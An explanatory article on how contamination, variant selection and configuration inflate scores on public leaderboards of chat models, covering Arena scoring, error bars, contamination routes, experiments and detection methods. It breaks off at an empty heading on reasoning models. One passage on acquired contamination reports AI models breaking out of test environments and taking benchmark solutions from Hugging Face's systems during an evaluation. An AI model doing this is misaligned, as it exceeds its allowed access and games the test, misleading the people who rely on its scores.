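# Benchmark contamination and selection effects in public leaderboards of chat models

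## What leaderboard scores measure, and which model they belong to

A leaderboard of chat models is a public table that ranks language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by their scores on a shared test. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues note in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) that companies use these tables to choose a model, researchers cite them to support claims to the state of the art, and funding bodies use them to judge progress. Critics have focused on two kinds of distortion. Benchmark contamination is the exposure of a model to a test's questions, answers or close variants, either in training or while it takes the test. Selection effects arise when somebody picks the best of several results and treats it as though it came from a single attempt. Either can raise a model's score without improving its ability to do new work of the same kind.

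The simplest leaderboards use a static benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, has 500 software engineering tasks, and a model's score is the share it solves. A snapshot of a leaderboard is its state on one date, including the models listed, the tasks or votes used to score them, and the scoring method. Xu and colleagues worked from a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 entries, two of which tied for the lead at 79.2%.

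Arena ranks models by visitors' votes, without an answer key. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or for a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking. The scores therefore measure which answers the site's visitors prefer on the prompts they enter. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on its text leaderboard, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second at 1,520.

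The remaining kind is the composite index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem that such an index addresses: two models have often not been run on the same benchmarks, and most benchmarks stop separating the best models within months or years of their introduction.

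### From votes to an Arena score

A plain win rate would favour a model that had met weak opponents. Arena therefore fits the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for paired comparisons, which assigns each competitor a single number. On Arena that number is the Arena score. If model A leads model B by d points, the probability that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

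and the fitting procedure looks for the set of scores under which the recorded votes are most probable. The base of 10 and the scale of 400 match the Elo ratings of chess; both constants appear in the Arena code that *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces. For a lead of 17 points, 10^(−17/400) is about 0.907, and 1/1.907 is about 52%. A lead of 100 points gives about 64%. The seven points between first and second place in November 2026 come to 51%, close to a coin toss on any single prompt.

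The 17-point gap comes from a real test. In March 2025 Singh, Nan and colleagues entered the same checkpoint of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, on Arena twice without telling the organisers (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the two entries were identical. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had an uncertainty of about 20 points either way, so the gap does not contradict the method, but it shows that a gap of that size can appear without any difference between the models.

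Only the differences between scores affect predicted win rates, so adding 50 points to every model would leave those rates unchanged. The operator therefore has to choose a reference point for the scale. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that Arena did this by fixing the score of one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. The paper also explains that a decisive vote has a weight of 2 and a tie a weight of 1, so a tie counts as half a win for each side.

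Singh and colleagues list the conditions for trustworthy scores. Sampling must be unbiased, meaning that the votes behind a score represent how the model generally performs. Preferences must be transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C, even if A and C are never compared. The comparisons must also form a connected network. If one group of models had only been compared with each other, the votes would determine their order within the group but not their position relative to other models.

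Arena takes steps to protect the first assumption. According to its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it reweights votes so that scores stay unbiased however often each model appears. In May 2026, when the site began to count votes from a new kind of battle inside ordinary chats, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that it added a term to the fit for each bias. These corrections account for which models are compared and under what conditions, but they cannot correct for a developer who has several scores and publishes the highest, which Singh and colleagues count as a breach of the same assumption.

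Transitivity in the Bradley-Terry model is stricter than the everyday idea, because the scores determine how often A should beat C as well as which should win more often. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Across pairs of versions of one model, the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times what the scores predicted, which turns an expected 70% win rate into 76%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of around 1.2, with intervals that reached or nearly reached 1, so the size of the effect among newer models is uncertain. Correcting for the effect hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so the formula is more reliable for ranking models than for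 predicting how often a new version will beat the one it replaces.

### The standard error of an accuracy

On a static benchmark the score is a simple proportion, and its uncertainty follows from textbook statistics. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating the questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The quantity of interest is the share of that population the model would answer correctly. For an observed accuracy p on n independent questions, the standard error is

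SE = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.792 and n = 500, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from roughly 75.6% to 82.8%. Halving its width would take four times as many tasks.

Part of this uncertainty comes from the choice of questions and part from the model, which may answer the same question differently on a second try. Repeating the test with the same questions reduces only the second part. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Averaging two answers per question then cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

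The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but they often come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will tend to miss several questions. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the standard error on DROP was 1.34 points when the grouping was taken into account and 0.44 points when it was ignored. Evaluations often seem to ignore such grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing from the same year that found that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

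When two models take the same test, the difference between their scores can be more precise than either score alone would suggest. Suppose one model solves 396 of 500 tasks (79.2%) and another solves 386 (77.2%). If they had worked on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, which is larger than the 2-point difference itself. On a shared set, tasks that both models solve or both fail don't affect the difference. If only one model succeeds on each of 50 tasks, with 30 solved by the first and 20 by the second, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points. If there are 150 such tasks, split 80 to 70, it is still 2.4. The gain in precision depends on how much the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, and Miller expects some overlap even between unrelated models. An analyst needs task-by-task results to calculate the smaller standard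 error, and a table of total scores does not contain them.

### One scale from many benchmarks

Composite indices are based on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare pupils who had sat different exams. It estimates the pupils' ability and the exams' difficulty together, using the overlap in who sat which exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but a model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML,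 which has a shallow slope, and 72% on ARC-AGI. A benchmark distinguishes poorly between models far above or below its difficulty, because they all score near 100% or near zero. As with Arena, the scale has to be anchored, and Epoch AI does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

This reduces a model to one number, which Ho and colleagues concede is a simplification. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Flaws in the underlying benchmark scores also affect the index. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself under consistent conditions but collected other scores from outside sources, which generally did not test every model with the same surrounding software.

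### From a training run to a row in the table

The model named in a leaderboard row is the result of a series of decisions by its developer. Training produces a series of checkpoints, from which the developer builds variants, candidate versions that differ in their later training or settings, and has to choose among them. According to Singh and colleagues, a developer near the end of this process usually has several variants of similar overall strength, each better at some tasks than at others. Arena allows developers to enter such variants under code names before release and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues counted 27 variants that Meta had there before it released Llama 4.

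Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, usually from Hugging Face, while a closed model is available only through its developer's app or a hosted service. Testers reach most large models of both kinds through an endpoint, a hosted service that answers queries using its own settings, filters and numerical precision. One set of open weights can have many endpoints. Epoch AI lists the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 both as served by its developer, Moonshot, and as served by the hosting company Fireworks. Arena lists Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at both 16-bit and 8-bit precision, and the two versions ranked 252nd and 255th in November 2026.

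The tester, or sometimes the developer, then chooses the settings. Many current models let the user choose how long they reason before answering. A system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, can also change the style and content of answers. The April 2026 edition of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed the provider of a public model to choose one. The harness is the software that presents the tasks, supplies any tools, allows or forbids retries and scores the output. On agentic benchmarks, where the model acts over many steps, much of the result depends on the harness. Xu and colleagues therefore define a "model" on SWE-bench Verified as the whole entry, including the agent software, and the leading score of 79.2% belongs to that combination.

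Leaderboards list OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026, in several configurations. Within two months, Arena had added it to the text leaderboard at high reasoning effort, to the coding leaderboard at extra-high effort inside a Codex harness, and to a leaderboard for agents at extra-high effort. The text leaderboard also gained a row for GPT-5.5 Instant. Epoch AI computes one figure for the model as a whole, so its table gives the same index value, 158.22, to a low-effort version and a pre-release version at extra-high effort. Neither practice is wrong, but a reader who compares GPT-5.5 scores from two tables may be comparing different things.

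The date in a model's name also matters. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 are separate checkpoints, and Epoch AI scores them at 126.0 and 121.8, respectively, with overlapping intervals.

### The parts of a reported score

A rough account of any figure on a leaderboard is

reported score = capability on the test + contamination + selection + configuration + noise

Capability here means the average result the model would get on new tasks of the same kind under standard conditions, which is narrower than general usefulness. Contamination is the increase in score from the model's exposure to the test material. Selection is the increase from choosing which variant, run or date to report. Configuration covers the endpoint, settings and harness, and can raise or lower the score. Noise is random variation in the particular tasks, answers and votes.

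The plus signs are a simplification, because the terms interact. Selection depends on noise and configuration, since choosing the best of ten variants gains nothing if they are identical and measured exactly. A harness that lets the model search the web may improve its work legitimately and also lead it to a published answer, in which case the score reflects both configuration and contamination. The size of an effect also depends on the model's starting point. On Epoch AI's curve for ARC-AGI, a boost equivalent to five points of capability raises the score of a model at 145 from 48% to 72%, but raises the score of a model at 165 by only about one percentage point. Readers therefore cannot simply subtract the inflation measured for one model on one benchmark from a different model's score or a score on a different benchmark.

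## How test material reaches a model and how far it raises scores

How much contamination raises a score depends on how the test material reached the model, how often the model was exposed to it, and what training followed. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) sort the routes into five types by the countermeasure each one gets past: direct, derivative, temporal, distributional and acquired. They argue that keeping the questions private, the best-known countermeasure, stops only direct contamination.

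### The routes

In direct contamination, the training data contains the test questions themselves. Developers collect so much pretraining text from the web that it includes published benchmarks. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI checked GPT-3's training data, it flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks. People also quickly copy new benchmarks to repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, according to the same paper. A developer who excludes the original file may still collect the questions from a page where users discuss the solutions.

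Copies also enter the smaller datasets that developers use after pretraining, for supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined Olmo 3, whose training data is public. They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in the model's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports 68 matches between benchmark problems and a fine-tuning mix of nine million examples. Most were problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, copied verbatim or lightly reformatted. An automatic search for shared word sequences found 26 of the 68, and manual review found the rest.

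Angulo and colleagues also count paraphrases and translations as direct contamination, because withholding the question would have prevented them. They cite a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues in which training on rephrased test questions raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's scores. Kocyigit and Yildirim note in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) that the same work found that translated questions also inflated scores.

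Derivative contamination occurs when a model is trained on the sources used to write a question. A private benchmark in clinical genomics may draw on published case reports, and a model trained on those reports can reproduce the diagnosis without having seen the question. Temporal contamination occurs when training data includes material published after the answer became known. A test may ask a model to identify the gene that causes a disease using only evidence available before the discovery, but later papers in the training data already contain the answer.

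In distributional contamination, a model has practised so many problems of the same pattern that it can answer a new one without the reasoning that the test is meant to measure. Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on benchmark-like problems can have this effect, which is close to what other researchers call training on the test task. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for a related kind of overlap, which they call semantic duplicates. These are training items that are worded differently from a test item but would still teach a model to solve it. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems they took from the programming-contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The MBPP figure partly reflects how ordinary its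 tasks are. For example, one asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers write often.

Acquired contamination occurs during the test. A coding agent may find the original bug fix in the project's version history, or a model with web access may find the answer key. In the most serious cases, the model breaks out of the test environment. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models took benchmark solutions from Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation in July 2026, though Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key. Because acquired contamination happens in a particular run, a benchmark's creators cannot rule it out in advance for everyone who uses the benchmark.

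The scheme is more useful as a checklist than as a settled classification. Two outside coders applied it to 29 documents, and their agreement on each item ranged from 0 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some values were low because hardly any document mentioned the type in question. The disagreement about acquired contamination was real, and was often about whether that type could apply to the test at all. None of the 38 documents in the final analysis, which included developers' system cards, addressed all five types.

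### Planting test material on purpose

Finding a test question in the training data does not show how much it raised the model's score. To measure that, researchers add test material to the training data themselves and compare the model's score with that of a model trained without it.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) built 2,048 new task families, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task displays a code and four candidate values, only one of which makes the program produce the right output. Nothing in the task indicates which value is correct, so a model that has not seen the answer can only guess. For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, giving each the correct values for a different half of the tasks. Every task therefore has an exposed and an unexposed result from the same model, so differences in difficulty cancel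 out.

Exposure raised accuracy on the SQL tasks by 3.2 points for Mistral 7B and 10.7 points for Gemma 4 31B, and on the Python tasks by 7.2 and 4.3 points respectively. When Singh changed the wording, the gains were almost the same, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. When Singh also changed the structure of the database or programming interface, they were 2.8 to 5.6 points. The design gives strong evidence that exposure caused the gains, but their size reflects an unusual set-up. Each private fact appeared 64 times in training, and the models could not work out the answers themselves, as they often can on a real test.

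### Copies and model size

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained small models from scratch on text that included questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, and held out 10,000 other questions for comparison. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, the ratio the "Chinchilla" scaling law recommends for a given computing budget. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, by the number of times each question appeared in the training data.

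| Parameters | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

More copies of the test material raised scores at every model size. When the amount of training text was fixed, larger models also gained more from the same number of copies. With seven billion tokens of training text, four copies added 5 points to the smallest model's score and 20 to the largest's.

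### Written answers and their length

A multiple-choice test only requires a model to prefer the right option, whereas a mathematics benchmark may require it to write a solution hundreds of tokens long. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied contamination of the second kind of test, using the 5,000 competition problems in the MATH test set. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved hardly more problems than models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum.

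A single copy did have a measurable effect on the models' loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the reference solutions. Almost all models with one copy had a lower loss than the researchers' fitted curve would allow an uncontaminated model to reach with unlimited computing power. This did not translate into correct answers, because a model that recites a solution has to get through every token without straying. Schaeffer and colleagues approximate its chance of doing so. When a constant loss of E per token dominates, the chance of completing a solution of T tokens is roughly

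P(T) ≈ e^(−E·T)

If E is 0.01, the model completes a 100-token solution about 37% of the time and a 400-token solution about 2% of the time. With enough copies, E falls close to zero, and the model can recite even long solutions.

Randomness in the model's output makes recitation harder still. Temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, and those of lightly contaminated models by a factor of about 2. In the largest model with 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

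These models had memorised text without learning any mathematics from it. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero. The models' small size probably explains much of that result, since the uncontaminated models could solve almost none of the problems either. A larger model that can already solve some of the problems can gain more from seeing similar ones.

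### Gains on questions the model has not seen

Spiesberger and colleagues split 250 items from MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, into two halves and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, paired with worked answers from a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or only semantic. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed the score. Accuracy on another detective-story test did not rise. They call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model improves on the benchmark but not on related tasks. The second test is weak evidence for this, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it throughout.

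The pattern varied by benchmark. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 8.7 points on the half of the benchmark they came from and 7.2 points on the other half. They also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate coding test, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like a real gain in coding ability. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one kind lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

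In another experiment, the researchers tried to match the contamination found in real training data by including four duplicates of each test item per 10,000 examples. MuSR scores on items without duplicates were 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training for Olmo 3 and two Qwen models, though part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the clean model got worse. The contamination was still heavy. The rate came from MBPP, whose tasks are unusually common, while the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR. They also duplicated 125 items at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, and the models went through that data ten times.

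### Whether later training removes the effect

The advantage a model gains from test questions planted in its training data can fade with further training. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model, then continued training on new text. After a further five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on those it had never seen. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found substantial forgetting, but the advantage on questions repeated 144 times was still statistically significant after the same amount of further training.

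The advantage disappears completely only if the later text is new. When Bordt and colleagues trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the advantage shrank and then levelled off above zero. Questions spread evenly through training had a stronger lasting effect than those concentrated at the beginning or the end. In a larger model, OLMo-7B, four copies each of four benchmarks raised scores by 17 points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared over the next 13% of the remaining training. About 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks.

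Nobody has run this experiment on a model the size of Llama 3 405B, so Bordt and colleagues estimated the effect from its training settings. Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. The share of an update made at step s that survives directly in the weights at step t is

w = (1 − γ_(s+1)·λ) × … × (1 − γ_t·λ)

where γ is the learning rate at each step and λ is the strength of the decay. On this calculation, the model has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. For OLMo-7B the figure is 40%. In the small model, forgetting was faster than the formula implied, which supports its use as a cautious estimate. It offers no reassurance about benchmark questions that arrive late in pretraining or in fine-tuning.

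A contaminated model's advantage can seem to vanish with further training and then return after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Kocyigit and Yildirim trained four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on a further 25 billion tokens. They added five copies of two test sets, MBPP and GSM8K (a collection of school arithmetic problems), to the first 2 billion. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. The researchers then applied fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to both, using only clean data, and in most cases the contaminated models pulled ahead by 2 to 4 points. GSM8K's test has 1,319 questions, so the margin of error on a single difference between two models is nearly 4 points if their scores are treated as independent. The evidence is mainly that the gap appeared across several models and both tests.

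After fine-tuning, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on HumanEval and on GSMPlus, an altered version of GSM8K, which suggests that they had learned some useful skill from the leaked material. The part of the GSM8K gain that did not carry over to GSMPlus grew with model size after fine-tuning but shrank with model size after reinforcement learning.

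Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems lowered the test-set loss of models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test set, but raised it for models that had seen more, apparently because it overwrote memorised solutions. Kocyigit and Yildirim's models saw only five copies, which puts them in the range where fine-tuning helped. For reasoning models trained on the test questions during post-training, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes most of the score inflation to fine-tuning and finds that later reinforcement learning makes the contamination harder to detect.

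The evidence for forgetting is therefore strongest when a few copies of the test material appear early in training, a long period of training on new text follows, and the model is tested before any post-training. The chat models on public leaderboards have all had post-training, so they do not meet the last condition.

### GSM1k and what came after

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders have looked for contamination by writing new versions of familiar tests. The best-known example is GSM1k, introduced in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). Human annotators wrote its 1,205 problems to match GSM8K, without help from language models. Other annotators solved about as many problems from each set in 15 minutes (4.4 from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8K) and could hardly tell the two sets apart.

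Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a drop of up to 13%, but the figure in the study's final version is 8 points. The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or none. A model with a gap could still be capable of arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

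Memorisation explained only part of the pattern. Models that gave higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its reward model, built from synthetic data, passed on information about the right steps. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their training data included a few GSM8K problems.

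Later experiments have made a small gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores harder to interpret. GSM1k copies the style of GSM8K, so any training that improves a model on problems of this type raises both scores and leaves the gap unchanged. Spiesberger and colleagues found gains of this kind on MuSR, and Kocyigit and Yildirim found them on GSMPlus after reinforcement learning. The leading models of 2024 may not have been trained on GSM8K, or they may have been trained on similar material and done equally well on both tests. Zhang and colleagues lean towards a third explanation, that strong models learn enough arithmetic to solve new problems even if they have seen those in GSM8K.

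### Answers found during the test

Models that search the web can find test material while answering, even if it was kept out of their training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that search and read web pages over many steps before they answer. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, whose searches and reasoning are open to inspection, on six sets of medical questions. They recorded three kinds of leak: search results that pointed to a site likely to hold the benchmark, pages that contained the question or its source, and pages that contained both the question and the answer.

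The third kind of leak had by far the clearest effect. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its current answer was right 19% of the time at the step before it found one, and 79% of the time at the next step. The jump is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers counted a step without any answer as wrong. The other kinds had no consistent effect on accuracy.

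The effect on the total score is less certain. Wang and colleagues estimate an inflation of up to 4 points, based on 149 biology, chemistry and medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 and 20.8% on those where no search result pointed to a suspicious site. But the agent's own searches determined which questions were in that subset, so the subset may differ in difficulty from the rest. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on the questions without suspicious results than on all questions. It found explicit answers to only three of the 149 Humanity's Last Exam questions, which can account for at most 2 points.

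MedMCQA is a better guide to the size of the effect because it had far more leaks. Web search raised the agent's score on it from 72% to 87%. Without the questions whose answers leaked, the score with search is still about 85%, so most of the improvement probably came from legitimate research or from pages that did not reveal the answer.

Exposure varied widely between products. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, Step Deep Research for 9, and Valyu Deep Research for none. Valyu seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. Valyu's leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

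### When contamination changes a ranking

If each score is the sum of a model's capability C and its gain from contamination G, then the reported lead of model A over model B is

(C_A − C_B) + (G_A − G_B)

If contamination raises two models' scores by the same amount, both scores are too high, but the models' order and the gap between them are still correct. Contamination reverses the order only if the weaker model's gain exceeds the stronger model's by more than the true difference between their scores.

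Test questions in the training data can put a smaller model ahead of a larger one. In Bordt and colleagues' table, a 350-million-parameter model trained with four copies of each question scores 55.7%, while a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with none scores 52.1%. The order can also change when both models have equal exposure. With no copies, the largest model leads the smallest by ten points, but with 144 copies of every question, both score about 96% and the smallest is a point ahead.

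Singh's *LeakScale* isolates the second case by using tasks on which both Gemma and Mistral scored at chance without inside information. After the same exposure, Gemma scored 7.6 points higher than Mistral on SQL and 2.6 points lower on Python. Gemini Deep Research found leaked answers to 60 of the 100 MedQA questions it was given, but it scored 97% without web search, which left little room for improvement, and 99% with it.

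## How contamination is detected, and tests built to avoid it

Contamination can change a ranking when it raises one model's score more than another's, so a fair comparison requires estimating its effect on each model's score. For most chat models, outsiders have neither the training data nor an uncontaminated copy of the model. Some detection methods need the training data, some need the probabilities a model assigns to text, and others need only its answers.

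### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test questions. The analyst converts the text to lowercase, removes punctuation, splits each question into overlapping runs of n words (n-grams), and searches the data for the same runs. A question counts as contaminated if enough of its n-grams appear. Of the main methods, only this one can identify which training document contained the question, as Braun points out in *Excess Separability* (2026).

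The result depends on n, the length of the run of text that must match. A search for short runs flags ordinary phrases, but a search for long ones misses questions in which someone has changed a few words. OpenAI's analysis of GPT-3 and a later study of the web dataset C4 used different lengths and clean-up rules, so their results are not directly comparable, according to Braun. The search misses paraphrases at almost any setting, and it missed most of the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data. For most models, outsiders also have to rely on the developer's account of what a search found.

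Benchmark authors can put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every file of the benchmark. A developer can then discard any document that contains the string from the training data, and an outsider can test whether a model can complete it. Benchmark authors have to add the string before they publish, and it protects only the copies that keep it. Someone who pastes a question into a forum will probably leave the string out.

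### Reading the model's probabilities

A likelihood test needs the model's probabilities but not its training data. For a text of T tokens, the model's loss is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. The analyst calculates the loss on the suspect questions and on comparison questions that the model cannot have seen, and treats an unusually low loss as a sign of exposure. But simple or formulaic text also has a low loss. One variant, Min-K%, averages only the least probable tokens, because unseen text usually contains a few surprises. Another compares the result with that of a second model, to allow for how predictable the text is in general.

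Researchers score contamination detectors by AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random seen item above a random unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Braun cites work by Duan and colleagues in which likelihood tests did barely better than guessing on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. Most pretraining text appears about once in a very large collection, and near-duplicates make it unclear which items count as seen.

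Studies often report higher detection accuracy because of the comparison set they use. Das and colleagues separated seen from unseen items in several popular test sets without querying the model. The unseen items were newer, so their topics and style distinguished them. Pooling weak signals over a whole dataset works better than judging single items, but it still requires a comparison set that differs from the benchmark only in whether the model saw it.

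A test devised by Oren and colleagues gets round this by using the benchmark as its own comparison. The order of the questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should have no preference for it. The analyst calculates the probability of the whole file in its published order, shuffles the questions, and repeats the calculation m times. If k of the shuffled versions are at least as probable as the published one, the p-value is

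p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If the model assigns a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in any of 99 shuffled orders, p is 0.01. Braun considers this the most statistically careful of the methods that work without access to the training data. However, it detects only training on the benchmark file itself, so it will miss a model trained on the questions one at a time, as paraphrases or in another format.

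If a model's weights are open, an analyst can also train a simple classifier (a probe) on its internal activations to separate suspect questions from comparison questions. Braun tried this on models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose and could not detect the contamination. The study's only apparently significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for the uncertainty in a correction the method needs. The probe's failure is only weak evidence that contamination leaves no traces in the activations.

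### Prompting a model for memorised text

When an endpoint returns only text, an analyst can test for contamination by asking the model to recite benchmark questions. The prompt may name the benchmark, give the first half of a question and request the rest word for word. Another version hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. Solving the problem would not reveal the missing option, so an exact match suggests that the model has memorized the question.

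A long, exact recitation is strong evidence that a model was exposed to the text. Little can be concluded if the model fails to recite it, because the model may refuse, misunderstand the request, or have learned from a text that it cannot reproduce. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) tested three related methods, which compare generated text with the original, on models whose training data is public. The methods' average AUCs for separating seen datasets from unseen ones were between 0.56 and 0.73.

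Their own alternative asks for one token at a time. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a document and records whether it predicts the next token correctly. The auditor then asks again, with extracts from three similar documents placed in front. If the document is new to the model, the extracts tend to help by showing it the topic and style. If the model has memorised the document, it is often right to begin with, and the extracts tend to get in the way. Counting only the predictions that change, the contamination score is

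score = predictions made worse / (predictions made worse + predictions improved)

In their illustration, the extracts spoiled 11 predictions and corrected 2 on a patent from the model's training data, for a score of 0.85. On a patent from 2025, the extracts spoiled 1 and corrected 10, for a score of 0.09.

Only about a tenth of predictions change. Lau and colleagues therefore query 16 positions per document, chosen from the words that the document shares with the extracts, where changes are more common. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 queries. On 11 open models, the method reached an average AUC of 0.95, close to that of the best method that uses probabilities. Post-training hardly affected this score. The comparison texts were newer than the training data, the weakness that Das and colleagues exposed. However, a difference in topic would not easily explain why relevant extracts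 make predictions worse.

The method failed on the models that people most want to audit. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token at about 1% of positions. For Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, datasets that the models had very probably seen scored close to datasets from 2026. All five models scored no higher on MMLU, a widely copied test from 2020, than on the new material. This does not show that they are uncontaminated, because a strong model predicts most of a familiar kind of text correctly with or without extracts. Very few predictions change, so the score depends on a handful of cases. The method also requires the auditor to write the start of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow.

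### Reasoning models

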